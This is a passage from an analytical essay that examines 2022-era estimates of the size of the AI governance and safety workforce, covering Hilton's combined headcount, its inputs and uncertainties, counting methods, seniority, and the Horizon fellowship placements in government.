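The two figures add up to 347. Two years earlier, the raw number of people in the database was 778, according to Leech (2020) in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Leech warned that the list had many false positives, including inactive people and people who worked on existential risk in general, and said its last big update had been in 2018. Hilton must have excluded a large part of the database, and his judgement about whom to exclude matters at least as much as the data.

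### How Leech counted academics

Hilton also took his second input from Leech's essay. Leech thought that effective altruists, who often argued that AI safety was neglected because so few people worked on it, were overlooking university researchers whose ordinary work helped without being aimed at the problem. For example, a computer scientist who finds out why an image classifier fails on noisy photographs may learn something that also applies to much more powerful systems.

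Leech made two models to estimate how many people worked explicitly on AI safety. One started with all effective altruists and filtered them by their interest in AI risk, whether they worked on it directly, and how much of their time they spent on it. The other was a headcount.

For the academics, Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and multiplied this by the share of their work that was relevant:

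relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that deals with short-term safety. CS is the part of the capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety.

None of these numbers is known, so take some made-up values. Let C be 90%, S 3%, CS 5% and SL 10%. The relevant share is then:

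(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.03 × 0.1) = 0.0075

With 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 675 people. Doubling SL from 10% to 20% would double the answer to 1,350, because SL multiplies both terms. Leech wrote that readers should not trust the models' averages, and invited them to put in their own values.

Leech also assumed that this academic work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed at the problem, which would make the 675 people in the example equivalent to 135. Several commenters thought the discount should be larger, since research done for another purpose seldom helps with the hardest parts of the problem. One was unsure whether doing relevant research for other reasons made it 10% or 98% less useful, a question that a headcount can't settle.

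The formula covers only technical research. To estimate the number of people in governance, Hilton divided Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups, adjusted the academic shares to fit his own definitions, and made a related estimate for relevant academic work outside computer science, which presumably includes law and political science. He arrived at 100 people, with an interval of 48 to 268.

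Academics affected the technical figure much more than the governance figure. The technical estimate was 580, with an interval of 125 to 1,848. The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, compared with less than 6 times for governance. Because the field has around 90,000 people, a tiny change in the share counted as relevant changes the estimate a lot.

The organisations' numbers were also flawed, and they were about two years old when Hilton used them. For example, Leech had listed 34 people at the Future of Humanity Institute, apparently by counting participants in a research scholars programme that he expected to grow but that did not.

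### The version of McAleese's count

For the third input, Hilton made minor changes to how McAleese had classified organisations, which lowered the governance estimate from 86 to 81, the low end from 41 to 36 and the high end from 203 to 193. These reductions of 5, 5 and 10 match McAleese's figures for the Center on Long-Term Risk, so Hilton probably moved that organisation out of the governance group.

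The interval of 36 to 193 is probably too wide, because it still rests on McAleese's method of adding up the low ends of the ranges and, separately, the high ends. McAleese also meant the ranges as 95% intervals, but Hilton presented the result as a 90% interval, which should be narrower.

### From three inputs to 400

| Input | Governance and strategy | 90% interval | Technical safety | 90% interval | Technical share |
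|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 151 | 51–359 | 196 | 76–536 | 56% |
| Leech, adapted | 100 | 48–268 | 580 | 125–1,848 | 85% |
| McAleese, adapted | 81 | 36–193 | 267 | 110–552 | 77% |

Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. This suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor. If one person guesses half the true number and another guesses double, their geometric mean is exactly right, while their ordinary average is 25% too high. For governance and technical safety, the calculation gives:

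∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

107 + 312 = 419

The total of 419 rounds to the published 400 at the nearest hundred, and the technical share is 312 ÷ 419, or 74%, about the published three quarters. The inputs agree less than the single figure suggests, since the technical share in AI Watch is little more than half.

The ordinary averages would be 111 for governance and 348 for technical safety. Their sum of 458 would round to 500, so the headline total depended partly on the kind of average Hilton chose, though the governance figure hardly did.

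The governance figure also doesn't depend heavily on any one input. Without AI Watch it would be 90, without Leech 111, and without McAleese 123. The figure could still be wrong if all three inputs share a mistake.

### Why governance stayed at 100

Before the revision, 80,000 Hours said that about two thirds of 300 people did technical research, which left about 100 doing other work. The revised estimate also left about 100, a quarter of 400. The whole increase was therefore in technical research, from about 200 people to about 300.

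The total rose by a third between late August and mid-December, but Hilton described the change as an improved estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. The inputs support this. The figure of 300 came from AI Watch alone, and in December the same database gave 196 technical people, almost the same as the earlier 200. Averaging only AI Watch and McAleese would have given 229. Leech's academics account for most of the rest of the rise to 312.

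The two governance estimates are both 100 partly by luck. Hilton's AI Watch figure rose from about 100 to 151, perhaps because he went through the organisations again with slightly different rules, but averaging it with the two lower inputs gave 107, which was rounded to 100. The second estimate is therefore not independent confirmation of the first. The matching estimates are also weak evidence of whether the governance workforce grew during those months, because rounding would have hidden a real increase of 10 or 20 people.

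The totals are just as unsuitable for measuring growth over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* later gave a figure of "only a few thousand people", but that was for people working on the most important challenges from AI, who may not be the same group.

### How much the inputs share

The original estimate of 300 people had an interval of 100 to 1,500, a 15-fold range. The interval for the new total of 400 was narrower, running from 200 to 1,000, a 5-fold range. Averaging several estimates justifies a narrower interval only to the extent that their errors are independent.

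These three estimates overlap. Leech consulted AI Watch's count when estimating the size of the field. Contributors to AI Watch got many of their names from team pages and LinkedIn, and McAleese used the same kinds of sources. An organisation with no public staff list, or a civil servant working alone on AI risk, could easily be missing from all three. Hilton also applied one set of definitions to all of them, so if he was too generous about what counts as direct work, he probably overcounted in all three.

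Hilton published an interval for the total but not for governance. A governance interval can be calculated under his assumption that the distributions are approximately lognormal, which means that the true number is, for example, as likely to be less than half the central estimate as more than double it.

Each interval extends a certain factor above and below its middle: 2.65 for AI Watch, 2.36 for Leech and 2.32 for McAleese. Their natural logarithms are 0.976, 0.860 and 0.840. If the errors are independent, the logarithm for the average of the three is:

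√(0.976² + 0.860² + 0.840²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.516

This corresponds to a factor of 1.675. Dividing and multiplying 107 by it gives a range of 64 to 179.

If the three inputs always err together, nothing cancels out and the logarithms simply average:

(0.976 + 0.860 + 0.840) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.892

The factor is now 2.44 and the range is 44 to 261.

The true range is somewhere between these extremes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, chosen only as an example, the range would be about 52 to 222. Clarke's estimate of 60 and Mauricio's of 55 are just below the range of 64 to 179, which would make them look too low. But if the inputs share even a moderate part of their errors, both estimates are inside the range, and Hilton's estimate gives little reason to reject them.

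Adding the same calculation for technical safety to the one for governance gives a total of 232 to 757 if the three inputs are independent and 154 to 1,147 if they err together. The published range of 200 to 1,000 is wider than the first and narrower than the second, so it allows for a good deal of overlap between the inputs' errors. People who quote "about 100" for governance usually leave out the interval, so their readers can't tell that the number could easily be half or double that.

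### People in complementary roles

Hilton also estimated that about 770 people worked in complementary roles, which 80,000 Hours rounded to 800. The interval was 2 to 2,357, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

80,000 Hours took the organisations with enough data in AI Watch, calculated the ratio of researchers to staff at each for 2022, and used the average to estimate how many support staff worked alongside the people doing direct work. With 419 direct workers and 770 support staff, direct workers would be about 35% of the total. The estimate of support staff depends heavily on this share. With the same 419 direct workers, there would be 419 support staff if the share were 50%, and 47 if it were 90%.

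The figure of 770 may well be too high. AI Watch includes the whole staff of some organisations because Rice couldn't tell who worked on safety, and counting their non-researchers makes support staff look more common. For example, an accountant at a company that mainly builds AI products would be counted as support staff without doing anything for AI safety.

In another respect, the figure is too narrow. Hilton's article gave journalism and earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) as examples of complementary roles. People in these roles would not normally be on the staff of an AI safety organisation, so the ratio leaves them out.

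Hilton did not divide the 770 people between technical safety and governance. If a quarter of them supported governance, the same share as in direct work, the governance total would rise by about 190 and nearly triple.

### Two days of work

Hilton spent three or four hours on the rougher estimate of 300, then about two days on this one. He expected mistakes in both his judgements about individual organisations and his calculations, but hoped they would roughly cancel out. He published his spreadsheet and asked for feedback.

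He stopped there because more work was unlikely to change anyone's decision, since the field would look highly neglected either way. The errors in the data were also large and hard to fix, and many of the judgements would still be subjective after another week of work.

This is a reasonable place to stop for someone deciding whether to recommend AI risk as a career. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how many governance specialists there were, because the governance figure is only a by-product of the estimate, a quarter of a rounded total. For that purpose, it might have been worthwhile for Hilton to spend another few days asking the dozen or so main governance employers how many of their staff worked on catastrophic risk. Their answers would have removed some of the guesswork, though the definitions would still have been debatable.

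Even an accurate count would not show how many people the field needed. A commenter, Sanjay, said they couldn't tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. In October 2025, McAleese replied under Hilton's post that a few thousand full-time equivalents seemed like the minimum, judging by the resources that similar problems had needed.

### Readers who expected more people

Some readers had found even the original 300 hard to believe. One asked in August 2022 how the number could be so low when AI risk had been at the top of effective altruists' agenda for most of a decade. Another, who had talked to many effective altruists focused on AI, also found it surprisingly low.

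Hilton answered in September that his definition was strict. It left out everyone still preparing for a career in AI safety. This probably explains much of the second reader's surprise, since many of the people someone meets who "focus on AI" may not yet have a job in it. Hilton added that the field had hardly existed ten years earlier, so it had few senior people to train newcomers.

Hilton also compared the 300 with the size of the effective altruism movement. He thought there were up to about 10,000 engaged effective altruists, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future, and concluded that 10% of "these people" worked full-time on existential risk from AI. It isn't clear how he got 10%, because 300 is 3% of the larger group and 15% to 30% of the smaller one. He thought the share was high for a movement with many other causes.

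The 100 people in governance would be 5% to 10% of the smaller group, whereas Clarke's 60 are about 2% of Muehlhauser's 2,600 longtermists. The share is higher partly because Hilton's count is higher and partly because he assumed a smaller pool. The comparison is valid only if nearly everyone counted was an effective altruist. Hilton believed this was roughly true, because he thought that hardly anyone outside the movement worked on existential risk from AI and that its members had probably founded most of the organisations that did.

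## Why the estimates differ and whom they missed

The seven governance figures for 2022 range from 55 to 151, but they come from only four separate attempts to identify who worked in the field. Mauricio's 55 is a correction of an early version of McAleese's table, the 81 comes from the final version of that table, with minor changes, and the 107 is an average of three other figures.

| Estimate | Source | Selected by | Roles | Unit |
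|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Mauricio | Employer | Research staff | Roughly FTE |
| 60 | Clarke | Motive | Any role in AI governance | People |
| 81 | Hilton, from McAleese | Employer | Anyone doing direct work | FTE |
| 86 | McAleese | Employer | "Researchers" in a broad sense | FTE |
| 100 | Hilton, from Leech | Employer, plus a share of academics | Anyone doing direct work | FTE |
| 107 | Hilton, combined | Average of 81, 100 and 151 | Anyone doing direct work | FTE |
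| 151 | Hilton, from AI Watch | Employer | Anyone doing direct work | FTE |

### Definitions and facts

Hilton applied the same rules to all three of his inputs, yet he got 151 from AI Watch and 81 from McAleese's table. Because the definition was the same, the gap of 70 people comes from whom each source lists and from Hilton's guesses about how many of them worked on catastrophic risk. The gap between 86 and 81 comes only from how Hilton classified the organisations.

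The estimates of 60 and 86 differ mainly because Clarke and McAleese defined the field differently. Clarke left out people without longtermist motives, which lowers the figure, but included field-builders, which raises it. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* names SERI, two similar initiatives and a Cambridge student group as field-builders, and none of these is in McAleese's final table. Clarke also counted people, while McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTE). If, as a hypothetical example, 15 of Clarke's 60 people worked half-time, the 60 would amount to 52.5 FTE, so converting the figure would widen the gap. A small part of the difference may be real growth, since Epoch AI did not exist in January 2022.

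Mauricio and McAleese disagreed partly because Mauricio used the word "researcher" more narrowly. Mauricio objected, for example, that the Future of Life Institute's website had no research section. Their dispute over CSET was also partly about definitions, because someone can publish on AI governance without focusing on safety. Their disagreements about Epoch AI and AI Impacts were more clearly factual.

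### People the counts left out

McAleese repeated his count three years later in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. A technical researcher objected that he was counting people at AI safety organisations, which missed many who did the work elsewhere. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number doing AI safety work. His 2022 table uses the same proxy, and AI Watch largely does too.

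Clarke's overview mentions several employers that have no row in McAleese's 2022 table. They are the American and British governments, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Legal Priorities Project (a legal research group) and the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together). Their staff could only have been counted among the 10 people under "Other". The Future of Humanity Institute and Anthropic have rows only in McAleese's technical table. Clarke lists the institute for both strategy and tactics research in governance, so at least some of its governance staff were probably missing.

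University staff are even harder to find, because many work on catastrophic risk only part of the time. If 50 professors of law or politics each spent one day a week on it, they would add 10 FTE, as many as McAleese gave GovAI, but none of them would appear on an AI safety organisation's staff page. Hilton's version of Leech's estimate includes only a guessed allowance for academics outside computer science.

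Some people also avoid advertising what they work on. An advocate who counted AI governance staff in the United States in 2025 found that some organisations apparently focused on catastrophic risk tried to look like mainstream think tanks with broad interests, while others wanted to avoid controversy or attacks from politicians. For this reason, the advocate kept the list of names private, although all the information in it was public. Nobody has measured how common such discretion was in 2022, when AI risk attracted less political attention. Any that existed would have lowered the counts based on staff pages and LinkedIn more than it lowered Clarke's insider guess.

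Other organisations were missing because the person counting had not heard of them or did not think of them as part of the field. The non-technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes ten organisations that were founded by 2021 but have no row in the 2022 version. Among them are The Future Society, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and Beijing-based Concordia AI. McAleese's 2025 figures for the ten add up to 107 FTE, more than his whole non-technical total for 2022.

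Adding the 107 to the 86 would be wrong, because the 107 is based on 2025 staff numbers and some of the organisations may have been much smaller in 2022. The ten also include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have 15 FTE each and work on many present-day effects of AI, so including them widens the definition as much as it corrects an oversight. Concordia AI, with 8 FTE, is a clearer omission.

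China is probably the largest gap in these estimates. Clarke listed it as one of five geographic hubs but named no organisation there. Even in 2025, a reader told McAleese that his technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that called themselves AI safety groups. McAleese had found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. Someone working mainly from English-language sources could easily miss Chinese institutes that experts on Chinese AI policy know well.

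### Do the totals keep rising?

Another reader of the 2025 analysis noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years. His 2022 model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the new one gave more than 100. The reader thought that each recount finds people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the latest count must also be missing people, and past revisions suggest that the true number is 50% to 100% higher.

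McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, which fits the reader's explanation, and had also changed his model. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation's staff grew steadily from its founding to the present. In 2025 he assumed that each organisation had been its current size since its founding. An organisation founded in 2015 that had 10 people in 2025 would have about 1 person in 2015 under the old model and 10 under the new one. The new model also gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff in 2010, the same number he estimated for 2025. The higher figures for early years therefore result partly from an error in the new model. McAleese accepted this when a third reader, who remembered at most 30 researchers in 2015, questioned the new figure of about 50.

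If the governance count of 86 were too low by the same proportion, the real number would be 129 to 172, a range that includes AI Watch's 151. This only weakly supports the higher figure, because the revisions the reader noticed were to the technical count, and readers' corrections to the governance table in 2022 lowered its total from 93 to 86.

### People the counts should have left out

The most obvious overcount comes from counting everyone at a broad institute as working on catastrophic risk, as AI Watch sometimes did. McAleese tried to estimate the relevant share at each organisation, but a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought even his 2025 figure for the centre was far too high.

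People can also be counted twice, especially when a list of individuals is added to a list of organisations. An early version of McAleese's technical table had a row for people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A commenter checked eight of the top authors and found that four or five were already in the table under their employers. McAleese then checked every author from the previous six months by hand. His governance table had no such row, so it was less exposed to this error. University centres create a similar problem, though, because their affiliates often have a main job elsewhere.

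Estimates can also count people who have left. McAleese's 2025 technical dataset has 629 FTE in total but only 604 at active organisations, a 4% difference, because three organisations had closed. It is much harder to spot one person leaving an organisation that still exists. Current staff pages usually drop former employees, but AI Watch often lacks the end dates that would show who has left.

AI Watch is the source most likely to include people who should not count, while McAleese's estimate is the most likely to leave people out because it relies on a short list of employers. If AI Watch's estimate is too high and McAleese's is too low, between about 80 and 150 people were doing direct governance work. But a commenter reported that AI Watch seemed to be missing GovAI, one of the field's main employers, so even the highest estimate may have left out many people.

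### Estimating the total from two lists

A better count would estimate how many people were missing from every list. The mark-recapture method, which epidemiologists use to count people, could do this if two teams compiled lists of names for the purpose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team collects 80 names from employers' staff pages. A second team separately collects 60 names from responses to government consultations on AI, and 40 people are on both lists. The first list then contains 40 of the 60 people on the second, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of the whole field, the total is:

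80 ÷ (40/60) = (80 × 60) ÷ 40 = 120

The two lists contain 100 different people (80 + 60 − 40), so the estimate is that 20 people are on neither.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the conditions for this calculation. Being on one list must not affect a person's chance of being on the other, and everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Researchers must match names correctly, and nobody may join or leave the population between the two lists. The French study easily met the last condition because it counted people who had already died. AI governance staff change jobs, so both teams would have to count them as of the same date.

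The first condition is the hardest to meet in a small field, where the best-known people tend to be on every list. If their presence raised the overlap from 40 to 50, the estimate would fall from 120 to 96. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* describes the same problem in counting patients. Severe cases were more likely to reach both the laboratory's list and the official one, which would make the estimated total too small.

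Other mistakes make the total too large. If the teams failed to match 10 people because their names were spelled differently, the overlap would fall to 30 and the estimate would rise to 160. People who arrive or leave between the two counts also raise the estimate, as *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* explains for children in Cambodia. That study also had fewer than ten matches, and with so few, one match more or less changes the estimate a lot. With two lists of 20 people, 4 matches give a total of 100, but 3 give 133 and 5 give 80.

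*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that checking whether two lists are independent requires a third source. Suppose a third list has 50 names, and 30 of them are also on the staff-page list. If 20 of those 30 people responded to consultations, but only 4 of the other 20 did, people on staff pages are much more likely to be on the consultation list, and the simple formula will give too low a total.

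It would also help to estimate the numbers in think tanks, companies, universities and governments separately, then add them up. The French researchers similarly grouped the deaths by age, sex or region where their two sources differed on these characteristics. But no calculation can account for people who could not appear on any list, such as civil servants whose work is confidential. The teams would also need to agree beforehand on who counts, because otherwise the total would look precise but combine two different populations.

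### Using job advertisements

CSET has estimated the size of a much larger workforce, the people who build AI systems in the United States. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) started with 1,023 job advertisements, 230 of which experts had marked as AI development jobs. They used these examples to write more than 60 rules for labelling advertisements automatically, applied them to 50,000 advertisements, and trained a classifier on the results. In a test on 108 other advertisements, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted 7 unrelated ones.

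They then calculated what share of the advertisements in each occupation were for AI development, and multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation. The share for data scientists was 52%, so if there were 100,000 data scientists, 52,000 would count as AI developers. The total across all occupations was about 519,000 people as of March 2026. CSET's previous definition, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million. The choice of definition changed the total by a factor of more than 50, whereas the highest and lowest governance estimates differ by a factor of less than 3.

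To find governance staff through job advertisements, researchers would first need advertisements that experts had marked as catastrophic-risk work, because keywords are not enough. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) found 367,439 American advertisements from 2018 to 2023 that combined AI skills with governance terms such as "compliance" and "risk management". Financial specialists had the highest share of such advertisements, and the study could not fully separate governance specialists from people whose jobs involved only a little governance.

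Even a good classifier would give unreliable estimates because the field is so small. If an occupation had 10,000 policy analysts and 5 of every 1,000 advertisements were for catastrophic-risk work, the method should give 50 people. If the classifier wrongly accepted another 10 advertisements in every 1,000, an error rate of only 1%, it would give 150. The span from 50 to 150 covers almost the whole range of the published estimates.

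Job advertisements are also an imperfect record. CSET notes that employers don't advertise every job, sometimes advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, and often copy standard wording that barely describes the daily work. In a field of about 100 people, missing a few unadvertised appointments would noticeably affect the count. Advertisements would be more useful for finding employers that nobody had thought to include, such as a general think tank hiring its first analyst of advanced AI.

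## Seniority and prior government experience

No published headcount for 2022 or 2023 shows how many people in the field were senior or how many had worked for a government. The evidence on both points is indirect and comes mostly from employers' remarks about applicants and the biographies of people on one fellowship programme.

Job titles are a poor guide to seniority, because a director at a small nonprofit may have only a few years of experience. In 2022, a third of the Future of Life Institute's policy staff were directors, and a third of the research fellows on the Leverhulme Centre's website had "senior" in their titles. The expert surveys are no better a guide. The sample in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, for example, was skewed towards senior people.

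### What employers were looking for

Clarke's interviews, published in June 2023, are the most direct evidence on experience. Clarke spoke to people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, but described their number only as "small". Clarke reports that all of the interviewees' organisations wanted people for policy development, but this could mean four organisations or ten.

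These jobs were hard to fill because they combine two kinds of knowledge that people usually pick up in different places: how AI works and could cause a catastrophe, and how a particular institution makes decisions, including how its practice differs from its formal rules. Clarke thought having worked in or near the institution was very helpful but not strictly necessary. Such experience may not transfer well between countries. A reader pointed out that someone highly qualified for this work in Britain could be badly underqualified in the United States or India.

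The think tanks wanted people who could manage officials and colleagues with different interests, and write a decision memo at short notice when an opportunity arose. Some AI companies wanted staff who understood how the company made decisions and could build agreement inside it. GovAI wanted researchers who could pursue their own agenda with little supervision. Rethink Priorities had just hired a research manager, after the lack of one had held back its growth. Its AI governance team had only eight members in September 2022, so one missing manager could limit how many researchers it hired.

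Clarke also asked where junior researchers fell short. Some knew too few facts, for example about the powers of government bodies, the relevant areas of law, or how the United States had regulated cybersecurity. Others wrote poorly or had trouble breaking a complex question into parts. Some put too much effort into learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up later. Clarke called these findings anecdotal. The interviews don't show how many junior people there were for each senior one, and the complaints are only weak evidence that the field had many people early in their careers, because employers everywhere complain about junior staff.

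Around the same time, someone who spoke one-to-one with AI governance professionals heard about similar gaps. The field needed people who had implemented agreements among several parties, people used to explaining technical ideas to policymakers, and security specialists. Most people acquire these skills over years in another job.

### People who came from government

A few prominent people had held important government posts. Jason Matheny, head of the American think tank RAND, had overseen policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist, had also worked there. Both appear in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a critical report from October 2023. In April 2023, Alstott wrote that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

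Matheny's career also shows why "came from government" is hard to define. He had already worked in AI policy outside government, as the founding director of CSET, before he joined the White House. He would count as someone with government experience, but not necessarily as an official whom the field had recruited.

Two people are too few to estimate a percentage from. But McAleese's 2022 table has no row for RAND, a large, general think tank, so if people with government experience tended to work at such think tanks, the headcounts could have missed many of them.

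### People newly placed in government

Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship sent people in the other direction. It trained fellows and paid for them to work on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The first 15 started in summer 2022, and the biographies published by Open Philanthropy show where they went:

| Placement | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
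|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 |
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** |

The programme therefore put only three AI fellows into government that summer. They went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, and a Senate subcommittee on space and science.

Three of the ten AI fellows had previously worked in federal agencies, one as a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission and two on fellowships at the Census Bureau and the National Science Foundation. None of these was a senior policy post. The programme placed three AI fellows in government, of whom only the former paralegal had earlier government experience. The other two fellows with federal experience went to think tanks.

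Most of the ten were early in their careers, and at least five were finishing a degree or had just finished one. The exceptions included a former senior director at the American Psychological Association, who had managed its relations with Congress and federal agencies, and a former senior solutions architect at the chip company NVIDIA.

Not all ten should be counted in the catastrophic-risk workforce. Three had worked at organisations in McAleese's non-technical table, but one fellow's placement was on a project about equity in civic technology, and another had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,869,940 for the cohort, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the programme and payments to some of the hosts.

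Applicants to the second cohort did not need experience either. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) invited both recent graduates and people with more than ten years of work experience. The selectors planned to give more weight to communication skills and temperament than to knowledge, because they could teach someone how congressional committees work but not easily change someone's personality. Clarke's employers, by contrast, saw a lack of such knowledge as a common weakness. The two views are compatible if a fellowship has time to train people and a small research team does not.

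The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of the first cohort, took over the programme. Its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks and then spent one or two years with a host. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 a year, and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said this was far below private-sector pay, but that higher salaries might attract people who would not stay in government afterwards.

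Politico counted "more than a dozen" AI fellows in October 2023, including those at think tanks. It named eight government offices where current or former AI fellows worked: those of three senators, two congressional committees, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. This means at least eight people who had entered government through the fellowship were working there, compared with three in summer 2022.

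Horizon's later totals are little help in estimating 2023 numbers because they combine AI with biotechnology and other fields. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated review for donors, reports that more than 50 fellows had been placed. Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025) mentions a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni.

Many fellows seem to have stayed in policy. Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed. Binghamton University's recruitment notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) puts the share of alumni who moved into full-time policy and government roles at over 90%. These figures include jobs at think tanks, so the share who stayed in government can be no higher. Any experience they gained would also have come too late to affect the 2022 workforce.

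### The dispute over the placements

Politico objected mainly to who paid the fellows. A 1970 federal law lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people working temporarily in government, but Open Philanthropy had its own concerns about AI and close links to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for congressional fellows to work on issues where their funder had policy interests.

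Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that attention to existential risk would distract lawmakers from current problems such as bias and misinformation. She also thought a licensing system would protect the few companies able to comply. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter, described the fellowships as an attempt by Silicon Valley to quietly sway officials from the inside.

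Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, direct fellows to particular congressional offices, or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation had taken no active part in selecting or placing fellows, even while it funded the first cohort. Both men pointed out that other groups also funded technology fellows in Congress. One such group, TechCongress, had placed a fellow with a House science subcommittee to work on AI research and standards, according to its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023).

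The congressional offices played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee, which had since hired its AI fellow full-time, said the fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding.

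The denial about screening is harder to accept for the second cohort. The 2022 call for applications listed "sufficient alignment" with Open Philanthropy's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks as one of the main selection criteria. Politico found similar wording in a document from August 2022, which also said applicants did not need to share any particular worldview. Someone can care about global risks without believing that AI threatens human survival. The wording was gone from Horizon's web page by October 2023, but people who applied for placements starting in 2023 did so under the earlier criteria.

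Horizon's independence from its first funder is also hard to judge. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had other donors and refused money intended to influence specific policy outcomes, but he did not tell Politico how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme was at least not tied to one party.

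Several effective altruists who discussed the report in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* considered it unfair, though one found the concern about conflicts of interest very reasonable. Supporters and critics largely agreed that outside fellows had so much influence because Washington had too few staff with technical expertise. Zwetsloot hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

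### A shortage of people or a problem with hiring

One explanation for employers' difficulties is that the field was so young that it had very few experienced people. The advocate who counted American AI governance staff in 2025 thought that most people with a rigorous understanding of catastrophic AI risk were computer scientists or philosophers, who usually had little political experience.

People with policy experience but little knowledge of AI were easier to find. Zwetsloot, who helped recruit staff for CSET in 2019, recalled that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to take a risk on technical experts who had never worked in policy. Rethink Charity's survey from the same year also gave some sign of an oversupply of such candidates. Employers therefore probably lacked people with both policy experience and knowledge of AI.

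*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, a 2025 essay, puts more of the blame on hiring. Its author had talked to dozens of experienced professionals at effective altruism conferences. Typically, they had taken an introductory course on AI safety, decided to change careers, and then been rejected in the early rounds of applications, even for jobs more junior than their previous ones. The author thought many lacked "context" (familiarity with the field's organisations, ideas, leading figures and culture) or had failed to show it. For some senior roles, the author expected managers to prefer a less experienced person who had this context and shared the managers' view of the risks.

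The essay also guesses that 30% to 50% of paid jobs never go through an open application round. Instead, managers ask their contacts for names, or volunteers and contractors move into paid work. A former official with no friends in the field would not hear about many of these openings.

The essay defines context more broadly than Clarke, who used the word only for knowing who was doing what in the field and why. The employers Clarke describes thought junior researchers spent too much time on this, which seems to contradict the essay. But they did want an understanding of the risks themselves, which the essay also counts as context. The essay's author expected context to matter less in specialised areas such as the governance of computing power, and more in strategy research and senior management.

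Insecure funding may also have kept experienced people away. The advocate found that political professionals with families and mortgages were reluctant to join a new organisation without secure funding, while students and idealists would accept jobs that depended on a six- or twelve-month grant. Because the budget was limited and uncertain, the advocate hired one or two people at a time and took all of 2024 to build a team of ten. Recruiters could have searched more widely, but their fee would have been about 20% of each new employee's salary.

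For 2022 and 2023, the case for a shortage is somewhat stronger. Clarke's interviews date from that period and are about governance, while the essay covers AI safety as a whole two years later and relies heavily on rejected applicants, who often got no feedback. But a manager who turned down former officials for lacking context would also tell an interviewer that good candidates were scarce. Employers' application records could help distinguish between the two explanations. If many former officials had applied for a policy job and most had failed in the first round, the selection process would deserve a closer look, whereas if few had applied, the problem would lie in recruitment or the supply of candidates.

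## Where the workforce was based

Policy experience is specific to a place, so one capital can have too few experienced people while another has more than it needs. A finished proposal names an office and the legal authority it would use, and neither carries over to another country. But research on when transformative AI might arrive is about as useful in London as in Washington.

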